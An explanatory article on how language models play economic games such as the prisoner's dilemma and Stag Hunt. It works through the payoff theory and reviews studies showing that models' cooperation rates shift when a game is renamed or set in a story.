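# Framing sensitivity of language models in economic games as a test of whether they grasp the game

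## The games, the payoffs and the idea of invariance

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on both their own choices and those of others. Its standard examples are small games with two or three choices and a number attached to every outcome. Economists and psychologists have long had people play these games to see whether their choices match the mathematical solution. More recently, researchers have done the same with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write by predicting text one fragment at a time.

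Language models often choose differently when someone renames a game or puts it in a story, even though every number stays the same. This is odd behaviour for a player that has worked out what the numbers imply, but people do it too, so it doesn't by itself show that the models fail to grasp the games. Interpreting it requires knowing the games, being able to tell when two descriptions describe the same game, and having some idea of how people play.

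### A prisoner's dilemma, worked through

The best known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma. Flood and Dresher, who devised it, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

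The prisoner's dilemma can be described without the story about prisoners. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual payoffs, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

If one player, Column, cooperates, the other, Row, gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row in both cases, so Row does not need to guess what Column will do. Game theorists call such a choice strictly dominant. Column faces the same payoffs and defects for the same reason. They get 1 point each, but would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

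Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. The other outcomes are not equilibria. Under mutual cooperation, either player can go from 3 to 5 by defecting, and when only one player cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

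All of this assumes that a player cares only about its own points. Suppose instead that Row cares about Column's points as much as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to Row, cooperation by only one player 5, and mutual defection 2, so cooperating becomes the dominant choice. A player can therefore understand the game perfectly and still cooperate, which is one reason a single cooperation rate is weak evidence about understanding.

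### Four games from four letters

The payoff R is the reward for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. T is the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) defines four games that differ only in how these payoffs rank. The numbers below are the 5, 3, 1 and 0 from above, rearranged for each game.

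| Game | Ranking of payoffs | T, R, P, S | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Defect | Defect |
| Snowdrift (Chicken) | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 3, 5, 1, 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Prisoner's Delight (Harmony) | R > T > S > P | 3, 5, 0, 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

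Two comparisons between payoffs determine the game. A player facing a cooperator compares T with R, and a player facing a defector compares P with S. Each comparison can go either way, which gives four games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Prisoner's Delight one action dominates, so only that action is, in Lorè and Heydari's word, "justifiable". In the Prisoner's Delight that action is cooperation, which is best for each player and for both together. The Stag Hunt and Snowdrift have no dominant action, so the best choice depends on what the player expects the other to do. In the Stag Hunt each player does best by matching the other, and both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria. In Snowdrift each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, and the two outcomes where one cooperates and the other defects are equilibria.

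Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating in the Stag Hunt earns 5p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/3, so cooperating earns more above that threshold and defecting earns more below it. The threshold in Snowdrift also happens to be 1/3, but there defecting earns more above it and cooperating earns more below it. Both games therefore have a third equilibrium, in which each player randomizes and cooperates with probability 1/3.

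Cooperating 40% of the time loses a model points in the Prisoner's Delight but may be sensible in a Stag Hunt, depending on how the model predicts its partner will play. The prompt usually gives it little information for that prediction.

### One round or many

The discussion so far assumes the game is played once. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and cooperating can benefit a player because it leads the other to cooperate later.

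In theory, cooperation breaks down when both players know which round is last. In round ten of ten, a player who maximizes points defects because there are no later rounds to affect. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not play this way. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* reviews two laboratory studies that compared ten rounds against one partner with ten single games against different partners. With a fixed partner, cooperation started at around 50–60% and fell steeply to around 20% in the last rounds. With changing partners, it started at around 20–30%.

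Repetition can also change which outcome is best for the pair. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) specifies, alongside the usual dilemma, a "harsh" version in which T is 7 instead of 5. Played once, this is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but over many rounds two players can take turns exploiting each other and average 3.5 points each per round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. A model that did not cooperate steadily in that game might therefore still understand it.

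### What it means for a language model to play

A model plays by answering a prompt, which typically lists the two actions, gives the points for each of the four outcomes and asks for a choice. The prompt for a repeated dilemma in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) also includes the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your total points over all rounds." This serves the same purpose as paying participants in a human experiment. The model gains nothing from the points themselves, so without some such instruction it is unclear why defecting should count as the right answer.

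The same prompt can produce different replies because the software picks each fragment of text at random, using probabilities that the model assigns. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. Suppose a model favours "Cooperate" over "Defect" by three to one at temperature 1. The odds rise to about four to one at 0.8 and to 243 to one at 0.2. The temperature alone can therefore make a mild preference look like a fixed choice, and two studies that use different temperatures may report different behaviour from the same model.

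Researchers therefore give a model the same prompt many times and count its choices. Lorè and Heydari set the temperature to 0.8, partly because chatbots used a similar default and partly because a lower setting would hide the randomness. They sampled 300 replies for each combination of game and story. The cooperation rate is the share of those replies that cooperate. With 300 samples and a true rate near 50%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points between two wordings is unlikely to be noise.

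Repeated games also need a program that records past rounds and shows them to the model before every move. The opponent is either a fixed rule or another model. The rounds of one match depend on each other, so they are not independent observations. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, ran 30 matches of ten rounds per condition and counted each match as one observation.

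### Why the description should not matter

Multiplying every payoff in the dilemma by ten turns 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 50, 30, 10 and 0. Defecting originally beat cooperating by 2 points if the other player cooperated and by 1 if the other player defected, and these gaps become 20 and 10. A positive multiplier rescales the gaps but never reverses them, so the best replies stay the same, and so do the Nash equilibria, which consist of best replies. Renaming the actions doesn't change the best replies either. If "Defect" becomes "Option B" and keeps its payoffs, its row still has the larger numbers.

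Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, shows that replacing a player's payoff u with αu + c preserves best responses and Nash equilibria, where α is any positive number and c may depend on what the opponents do but not on the player's own choice. For instance, adding 10 dollars to a player's payoff in every outcome where the other player defects does not change the player's best reply, since they get the 10 dollars whatever they choose. Tewolde also proves that, among changes that act on each payoff separately, only these preserve the equilibria of every game.

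Some games keep the same solution under a wider range of payoff changes. Squaring the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma gives 25, 9, 1 and 0, and defection still dominates, because that depends only on the ranking of the payoffs. Squaring the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, however, lowers the threshold for cooperating from one third to one seventeenth. This difference matters if points stand for money and a player values the second million less than the first. Scaling up the dollar amounts could then justify a different choice in the Stag Hunt, but it could not justify cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for a player who cares only about its own money.

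A payoff-preserving change alters how a game is presented but leaves all the stated incentives the same, up to renaming or rescaling. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* contains a good example. One prompt calls the game a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and offers the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other drops the name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting them for personal gain. Both versions last ten rounds, have payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and instruct the model to maximize its points.

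### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

Human players respond to such changes. The standard demonstration is *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), in which people played one prisoner's dilemma under two names. It compared how well the name and the players' own reputations predicted their moves. People cooperated more often in the "Community Game" than in the "Wall Street Game", according to *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues, 2024). The name also seems to have changed what players thought the other person would do, according to *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014).

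Eriksson and Strimling measured such effects in their own experiments with a four-person public goods game. Each member gets 100 units and decides how much to put in a pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally. A unit put in the pot returns half a unit to the giver, so keeping everything is the dominant strategy. People said they would contribute 57 units on average when the game was called "The Teamwork Game" and 41 when it was called "The Paying Taxes Game", though these were hypothetical choices by only 90 people. A separate group of 193 got the game with no name and supplied the frame themselves. Those who said it reminded them of teamwork offered 56 units, and those who didn't offered 45.

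A neutral baseline is hard to construct because even a bare list of payoffs is a presentation. The list may remind a person, or a model trained on human writing, of something in particular.

The direction of the effect is less dependable than the famous result suggests. Eriksson and Strimling describe an experiment in which the word "community" raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Germany, probably because *Gemeinschaft* has more negative associations there. In a repeated game in which one player moved before the other, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports higher contributions under the Wall Street name, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs about each other. People do respond to wording, but "people cooperate more when the game sounds friendly" is too simple a benchmark for models.

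### A test in two parts

If a player's choices come from the incentives, they should stay the same when only the game's description changes (invariance) and shift when the incentives change so that another action becomes better (payoff responsiveness).

To test whether a model grasps a game, an experimenter should check both that its answer stays the same when only the wording changes and that it changes when new payoffs warrant a different choice. A program that always printed "Defect" would pass the first check without understanding anything. A model that changed its answer at every rewording would sometimes also change it when the payoffs changed, and an experimenter who tried only one wording could mistake this for calculation.

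Failures of invariance can be large, and their size varies greatly between models. Ye and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 that it was a strategic player trying to maximize its payoff, and varied only whether that instruction was laid out as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. The model's cooperation rate in a ten-round dilemma changed by as much as 76 percentage points. For another of the four models they tested, the rate changed by 1 point.

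Tests of responsiveness need more careful design, because many changes to the payoffs do not change the best choice. Raising T from 5 to 7 makes defection more tempting, but defection was already dominant, so a points-maximizer playing once has no reason to change its choice. Cutting T from 5 to 2 puts it below R and turns the game into a Stag Hunt, in which a player who expects cooperation should cooperate. A model that still defects may be responding to the game's familiar appearance instead of its payoffs.

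Even for people, the evidence on how payoffs affect cooperation is limited. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) called this knowledge "incomplete" and ran three experiments with 1,993 participants to improve it.

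## Business partners or friends: the same four games under five cover stories

Lorè and Heydari's experiment runs both parts of this test at once by varying the payoffs and the story separately. They gave the four games to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2, and put each game inside five cover stories. Each model made 6,000 choices, 300 for each of the 20 combinations of game and story. All three models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to current systems. The experiment still matters because later studies of framing build on it or dispute it.

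### Two prompts and one set of numbers

All four games use the payoffs 10, 5, 3 and 2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator (T) pays 10, mutual cooperation (R) pays 5, mutual defection (P) pays 3 and cooperating with a defector (S) pays 2. Snowdrift swaps the two lowest payoffs, so cooperating with a defector pays 3 and mutual defection pays 2. The Stag Hunt instead swaps the two highest, so mutual cooperation pays 10 and defecting on a cooperator pays 5. The Prisoner's Delight makes both swaps.

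With these payoffs, a player needs to know very little about the other's plans. In both the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, cooperating and defecting have equal expected payoffs when the other player cooperates with probability 1/6, down from 1/3 with the earlier payoffs. A player who gives the other even a one-in-five chance of cooperating should therefore cooperate in the Stag Hunt and defect in Snowdrift.

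Each model received the story first, as a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer sets before a conversation starts), and then the payoffs as a user message. The five stories were a summit between two nations, a meeting between two chief executives, a meeting of industry leaders on environmental policy, a talk between teammates who both want a promotion, and a chat between friends. The options were "C" and "D" with every story.

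In the business story, the model is the chief executive of a firm that has neutral relations with another firm. It must pick one of two strategies before a one-time meeting, and its goal is to "accrue the largest profit to your firm, measured in points". In the friends story, two friends each choose between two codes of conduct, also only once. The model's goal is to choose the code that is "most beneficial for your friendship" and fits its personal values, "measured by a subjective score in points". The same payoff message follows every story, with a list of the four outcomes and the instruction to get the highest possible score.

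### What the models chose

Lorè and Heydari published their cooperation rates as bar charts. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read the business and friends rates off those charts and converted them to counts out of 300. They ran no models themselves, so the figures below are approximate readings of the 2023 data.

| Game | GPT-3.5, business | GPT-3.5, friends | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends | LLaMa-2, business | LLaMa-2, friends |
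|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8.7% | 32.3% | 0% | 98.7% | 3.3% | 91.3% |
| Snowdrift | 13.0% | 34.0% | 0% | 99.0% | 14.0% | 93.0% |
| Stag Hunt | 16.7% | 33.7% | 81.7% | 99.7% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19.0% | 43.3% | 100% | 100% | 86.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 never cooperated when the dilemma was between chief executives but cooperated 296 times out of 300 when it was between friends, which is close to the largest shift a change of story could produce.

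The business columns show how much each model responded to the payoffs. GPT-4 never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and always cooperated in the Prisoner's Delight, which is the right choice in both games for a player who wants points. LLaMa-2's cooperation rate changed by 83 percentage points between the same two games, and GPT-3.5's changed by 10. As a chief executive, GPT-3.5 defected 81% of the time in the Prisoner's Delight, where defecting loses points whatever the other player does.

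When the players were described as friends, GPT-4's choices no longer varied much between games. It cooperated at least 98.7% of the time in all four, so these results alone don't show whether it took the payoffs into account.

Lorè and Heydari call GPT-4's play coarse because it treats four games as two kinds, and they credit LLaMa-2 with a finer grasp because its business rates climb in four steps. This seems too hard on GPT-4. The four games have only two different best answers for a player who thinks the other has a better than one-in-six chance of cooperating, and GPT-4's play under the business story comes close to those answers. LLaMa-2's intermediate rates might reflect an understanding that both choices are defensible, or they might be ordinary randomness at a temperature of 0.8. Lorè and Heydari point out that it sometimes cooperated in the dilemma and defected in the Delight, in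 each of which only one choice is defensible.

GPT-4's pattern also has a less flattering explanation. Getting the top payoff of 10 requires choosing "D" in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift and "C" in the other two games, so a player who simply went for the biggest number would make the same choices. The experiment can't distinguish this rule from real best-reply reasoning.

The benchmark for the two middle games is also awkward. Lorè and Heydari compare the models with the mixed equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability 1/6. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 16.7% of Stag Hunts between chief executives, matching this benchmark, but it cooperated at similar rates in every other game. A model that ignored the game and always cooperated at about that rate would match the benchmark about as well.

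### Weighing the story against the game

To compare the influence of game and story, Lorè and Heydari fitted a logistic regression for each model to predict the chance of cooperation from nine yes-or-no variables, one for each game and each story. They then used dominance analysis to divide the credit for the predictions among the variables.

Dominance analysis scores each variable by how much it raises a regression's R², a measure of fit where 0 means the regression does no better than always predicting the average. To score a variable, the analyst adds it to every possible set of the other variables and records how much R² rises each time. The score is the average of these gains, taken first over sets of the same size and then over the sizes.

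Suppose there were only two variables, and "game" alone gave an R² of 0.5, "story" alone gave 0.2, and both together gave 0.6. Game adds 0.5 when it is entered first and 0.4 when it is entered second, so its score is the average, 0.45. Story adds 0.2 or 0.1, so its score is 0.15. The two scores sum to 0.6, the R² of the full regression. Scores computed this way sum to the full R² for any number of variables.

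GPT-4's four game variables scored 0.158 on average, and its five story variables scored 0.049. LLaMa-2's averages were closer, at 0.056 for game and 0.046 for story. GPT-3.5's were 0.0025 for game and 0.0082 for story, so the story mattered more than the game, and Lorè and Heydari conclude that GPT-3.5 is highly sensitive to context.

That conclusion holds only when the effect of the stories is compared with that of the game, which was small. The scores for all nine variables total about 0.88 for GPT-4, 0.46 for LLaMa-2 and 0.05 for GPT-3.5, so neither the story nor the game helped much in predicting what GPT-3.5 would do. In absolute terms, the stories affected GPT-4 far more than GPT-3.5. The friends story alone scored 0.161 for GPT-4 and 0.016 for GPT-3.5.

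A single score per variable also doesn't show which games a story affects. The friends story had no effect on GPT-4 in Prisoner's Delight, where the model already always cooperated, but it almost completely changed the model's behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

For GPT-4, most of the framing effect comes from one of the five stories. The other stories had smaller effects, not always in the same direction. The environmental story made GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 more cooperative in the dilemma than the business story did, while GPT-3.5 tended to defect under both.

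### A score for invariance

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues score invariance from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 if it cooperates equally often under two stories, and 0 if it always cooperates under one and never under the other. Scores in between depend on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Let b be the cooperation rate in the business story, f the rate in the friends story and m the average of the two. The distance from b to m, measured in bits, is

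D(b, m) = b · log₂(b/m) + (1 − b) · log₂((1 − b)/(1 − m)),

where a term that starts with zero counts as zero. D(f, m) has the same form. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of D(b, m) and D(f, m), and the robustness score is 1 minus that average. When there are more than two stories, the full version of the score uses the pair that lies furthest apart.

For GPT-4 in the dilemma, b is 0, f is 0.987 and m is 0.4935. D(b, m) is log₂(1/0.5065), or 0.981. D(f, m) is 0.987 − 0.069, or 0.918. The average is 0.950, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score of 0.05.

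For GPT-3.5, b is 0.087, f is 0.323 and m is 0.205. The two distances are only 0.075 and 0.055, so the score is about 0.94.

By this measure GPT-3.5 is by far the more robust player, because it mostly defected whatever the story or the game. In the Prisoner's Delight it scores 0.95, although it usually picked the worse action under both stories. GPT-4 scores 1.00 in that game by always picking the better one. The formula does not include payoffs, so it cannot distinguish a player who has worked out the game from one who ignores it. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues accept this, and say that the score measures reliability and should not be used to rank strategic skill.

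They report averages over the four games of 0.967 for GPT-3.5, 0.731 for LLaMa-2 and 0.651 for GPT-4, after shrinking every departure from 1 by 30% to check that the framing effect would survive a much weaker result. They chose the 30% figure, and it doesn't estimate the error in reading the charts. Without the shrinking, the averages are about 0.95, 0.62 and 0.50.

### How much of the game stays the same

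Only the friends story gives the two players a shared aim. In the other four stories, the model is to pursue its own side's advantage, whether that is profit, national gains, promotion, or a company's interests and image. It is therefore unclear whether switching to the friends story preserves the payoffs.

On a literal reading, the friends version is the same game. The points are supposed to measure how good each outcome is for the friendship and for the model's values, so the 10 for defecting on a friend already accounts for the damage, and 10 is still more than 5. But a looser reader could easily assume the points leave something out, which would make it a different game. Both the wording and the goal changed when the rate shifted from 0% to 99%, and the experiment has no condition that separates them, such as two friends told to maximize their own points.

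Maximizing the pair's total would not justify cooperating with a friend the model expected to cooperate, because two cooperators collect 10 points between them in this dilemma, while a defector and a cooperator collect 12. The model would need another reason, such as fairness.

The word "friend" may also lead models to consider future meetings, since people expect to see their friends again, even though the prompt makes the choice a one-time event. When Lorè and Heydari asked GPT-4 to explain its choice in this setting, it wrote that the friendship "would carry weight beyond this interaction". It also treated the single round as a reason to cooperate, since there would be no later chance to make amends, whereas game theorists usually see a single round as a reason not to cooperate.

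These explanations are anecdotes from a few runs. The journal version, *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024), cautions that the reasons a model gives need not match the process that produced its choice. Some of the reasons contain errors that fit the results. Playing the Prisoner's Delight as a chief executive, GPT-3.5 listed the payoffs correctly and then called 2 points higher than 3. GPT-4 tended to call every game a Prisoner's Dilemma. It did so in the Stag Hunt but still cooperated, arguing that the other executive would also see the benefit. That argument is sensible in a Stag Hunt.

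In the main experiment the models had almost no room to reason. Lorè and Heydari told them to think step by step but to answer with exactly one letter and no explanation. They also capped replies at 50 tokens (word fragments) for the OpenAI models and 8 for LLaMa-2. Models of that generation worked through problems in the text they produced, so a one-letter answer is closer to a first reaction than to a calculation. That may explain part of GPT-3.5's poor play, but it is less clear that it explains the friends effect, because GPT-4 still chose to cooperate in the example where it wrote out its reasons.

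*Framing the Game* (2025) objects that Lorè and Heydari used only five fixed stories and listed the payoffs outright, which signals to the model that it is playing a game. Five stories are too few to show how stories in general affect a model. But the second objection makes the friends result more striking, since GPT-4 abandoned its usual play even with the payoffs in its prompt.

### Competitors, allies and human players

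Lorè and Heydari had no human participants. *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (2024), by Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels of Bonn and Cologne, comes closer to a comparison with people. They had two copies of GPT-3.5, or two copies of GPT-4, play a prisoner's dilemma over ten announced rounds. Mutual cooperation paid each player 20 cents, and mutual defection paid each 8 cents. If only one defected, the defector got 28 cents and the cooperator got nothing. In each round, one copy moved first and the other replied. They ran 200 pairs per model for each story, at a temperature of 1.

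In the neutral version the model was simply "together with another participant". In the enemy version the two had a joint enemy, and cooperating helped to deter it. In the competition version they were rival sellers in a market. The actions were always labeled "OPTION 1" and "OPTION 2". Engel and colleagues left out any instruction to maximize earnings because they wanted to see how the models behaved without one.

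They set the results beside an earlier experiment by Engel and Rand, in which people played the same payoffs under the same stories.

| Story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Joint enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

The competition story lowered cooperation by 17 points among people, 20 in GPT-3.5 and 58 in GPT-4. The enemy story did not significantly change cooperation among people but reduced it in both models. GPT-4, the more capable model, was more sensitive to framing than GPT-3.5, and its choices also changed more between the business and friends stories.

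Engel and colleagues admit that the comparison with people is loose, because people played a single round while the models' figures average ten. Comparing first rounds is fairer. GPT-4's first-round cooperation rate under competition was between 50% and 70%, a range that includes the human figure, and the gap opened in later rounds. In the neutral condition, however, GPT-4 cooperated more than 90% of the time in its first round, compared with 74% for people, so its drop from neutral to competition is still larger than theirs.

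In the competition story, cooperating means fixing prices, and the prompt describes the result as the two sellers managing to "successfully exploit customers". A model might therefore defect to protect the customers, a motive that the neutral story doesn't provide. Unlike the competition prompt, the neutral one also mentions that both players are better off if both choose the first option.

Engel and colleagues then had GPT-4 move first against human players in a Cologne laboratory, with about 100 pairs for each story. Cooperation fell overall, and the stories had less effect. The competition story no longer lowered GPT-4's cooperation significantly, and the enemy story now raised it by about 16 points. The stories did not significantly change the human players' choices. So the effect of a story depended on who the other player was, even with the same model and payoffs.

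### Newer models

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues call for a direct replication that records the exact model versions, prompts and raw replies. None of the later studies described here reruns the chief-executive and friends prompts, but they show that story effects also appear in models newer than GPT-4.

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families two descriptions of the same vote. Everyone in the world picks A or B. Those who pick A survive, and those who pick B die unless B gets at least half the votes. The first description begins with the fact that choosing A means survival. The second begins with what happens if a majority picks A, and adds that everyone survives if a majority picks B.

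The models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the first description and 68.8% of replies to the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went only from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%.

The two descriptions are equivalent except at an exact tie, which the second does not cover. Readers of the second must also infer that A is always safe, so some of the shift may come from models failing to do so. Wang and Zhang set the temperature to 0.1, which exaggerates mild preferences.

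There is similar evidence from newer models in the two-player dilemma. Ye and colleagues found that models cooperated more under morally loaded instructions than under standard game-theory wording, with the same payoffs. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which examines how models play when they learn how similar the other player is to them, reports less cooperation when the prompt stresses differences instead of similarities. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, and found that they defected about 91% of the time on average when given only a dilemma's payoffs, and far less often when the dilemma was set in a realistic story.

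## Dilemmas hidden in realistic stories

Lorè and Heydari always gave their models the payoffs, but someone facing a real dilemma at work or in politics rarely gets a table of points. In *Framing the Game*, Isaac Robinson of Oxford and John Burden of Cambridge removed the numbers and had models make choices inside thousands of different stories, each with a prisoner's dilemma built into the plot.

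### Six thousand small dilemmas

Robinson and Burden had another model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, write the stories. They gave it the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and told it to make each character's result depend on both characters' choices without stating the numbers. Each story had one of ten topics, such as business, sport or world politics in the fifth century, a real or imaginary setting, and two characters who were allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances. Llama wrote 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations.

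In one story, the model plays the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan conditions. Both have moderate success if both are strict, and both struggle if both are flexible. If only one is strict, it is left frustrated while the other gains reputation or influence in the short term.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama itself read every story, picked A or B and gave a reason. Robinson and Burden told the models to consider only the situation described and to ignore any future dealings. They set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness, so a cooperation rate of 60% means that the model cooperated in 60% of the stories, not in 60% of its replies to one story.

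GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time, with neutral acquaintances 61% and with enemies 44%. Llama's rates were lower and closer together, at 54%, 49% and 40%. Topic also mattered, with Llama cooperating in 75% of stories about twenty-first-century world politics and 26% of stories about sport.

GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time overall, whether the stories were set in a real or an imaginary world. But when the characters were fifth-century allies, it cooperated in 98% of the real-world stories and 37% of the imaginary ones, and the other two models' rates dropped by similar amounts. That 61-point drop moves the overall average by only 2 points because it occurs in one of 30 combinations of topic and relationship. Robinson and Burden don't know what caused the drop.

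The 98% and the 37% come from two different sets of 100 stories. Llama may have made cooperation more attractive in the stories based on real Roman-era allies. If so, GPT-4o was responding to a different situation as well as a different setting.

Robinson and Burden made a cleaner comparison by showing each model every story twice, once with cooperation as option A and once as option B. Nothing else changed, so the plot can't justify a different choice. Llama and Claude still switched in 15% of the stories and GPT-4o in 21%. Cooperation usually fell when the cooperative option came second, and in five of the combinations GPT-4o's rate fell by more than 30 percentage points. These are real failures of invariance, though about four choices in five stayed the same.

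### In what sense the choices were predictable

Robinson and Burden describe this variation as largely predictable. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, on 80% of each model's decisions and used it to predict the remaining 20%. Its only inputs were the topic, the relationship, the type of world and whether the cooperative option came first.

The classifier was right 74% of the time for Llama, 71% for Claude and 70% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of stories, so always guessing "cooperate" would have been right about that often, and the classifier's advantage there was modest. Robinson and Burden also report the classifier's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen case of cooperation as more likely to be cooperative than a randomly chosen case of defection. The classifier scored between 0.78 and 0.83, where random guessing scores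 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

A second classifier used a numerical summary of each story's text and did slightly better, reaching 82% accuracy for Llama. Its advantage may be partly artificial, because Robinson and Burden split the decisions at random and could have put one showing of a story in the training set and the other in the test set.

So someone who knows what kind of situation a model is in can often guess what it will do. But a model can be perfectly predictable and still fail the invariance test completely, for example by always cooperating with allies and always defecting against enemies.

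### Naming the dilemma did not settle the choice

The models' justifications count against the simplest explanation for these results, which is that the models missed the game inside the story. Robinson and Burden had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check whether each justification explicitly mentioned the prisoner's dilemma or game theory. Depending on the model, between 16.5% and 70.5% of the justifications did.

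Robinson and Burden found "equal degrees of variance" in a model's decisions even in stories that the model itself called a prisoner's dilemma. A model could write that it was facing a prisoner's dilemma and still cooperate in one story and defect in the next, though one would expect a model that recognized the game to settle on one answer, probably defection.

This is perhaps the most important result in the paper, but the evidence for it is weak. Robinson and Burden give no figure for the variance, and they report that cooperation changed a little when the justification mentioned game theory. Naming a game is also easier than working out its payoffs, and a model can attach the name to a choice it would have made anyway. Other evidence on how recognising a game affects a model's choice is mixed.

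### Autonomous weapons and rushed consent forms

Cobben and colleagues built GT-HarmBench to find out whether models choose harmful actions when the stakes are high, but it also turned out to test framing. The stories are based on the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks from AI. GPT-5.1 judged which of six simple games could describe each risk and wrote a story for every match. After filtering, 1,535 stories remained, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas and 379 games of Chicken, also called Snowdrift.

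In a typical dilemma, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. Each player's story is about 300 words long and avoids game theory terms. GPT-5.1 also gave every outcome a number between −10 and 10, but the standard version leaves the numbers out.

Each model answered every story twice, once from each side, without seeing its other answer. In the dilemmas, Cobben and colleagues counted how often both answers were cooperative. This measure is stricter than a cooperation rate, because a model that cooperated 70% of the time on each side, independently, would cooperate on both sides only 49% of the time.

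Averaged over 15 models, both sides cooperated in 47% of the dilemmas and both defected in 32%. The models differed widely, as the table shows for eight of them. The last two columns are for games in which Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed only the payoffs. Those figures are the story figures plus the changes they report, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Story: both cooperate | Story: both defect | Payoffs only: both cooperate | Payoffs only: both defect |
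|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75% | 9% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 21% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 5% | 29% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 6% | 8% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 65% | 0% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 91% | 0% | 100% |

Chance doesn't explain these differences. Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 stories. On average, 92% of a model's runs on a story agreed with its most common result for that story.

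### Adding numbers, shuffling options, removing the story

Cobben and colleagues changed the presentation in three ways. The first change added only the numerical payoffs to the stories. Fourteen models played both versions. With the payoffs added, the share of games ending in a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7 percentage points across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken together, and the share ending in the outcome with the highest combined payoff fell by 10.6 points.

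In these dilemmas, mutual cooperation gives the highest combined payoff. In Chicken, the combined payoff is usually highest when both sides give way. Neither outcome is an equilibrium.

The effect varied between models. The share of games with the best combined result fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. It barely changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs lead models to reason in a more self-interested way. That fits the result, but so does a more mundane explanation, that some models treat any number beside an outcome as a score to maximize.

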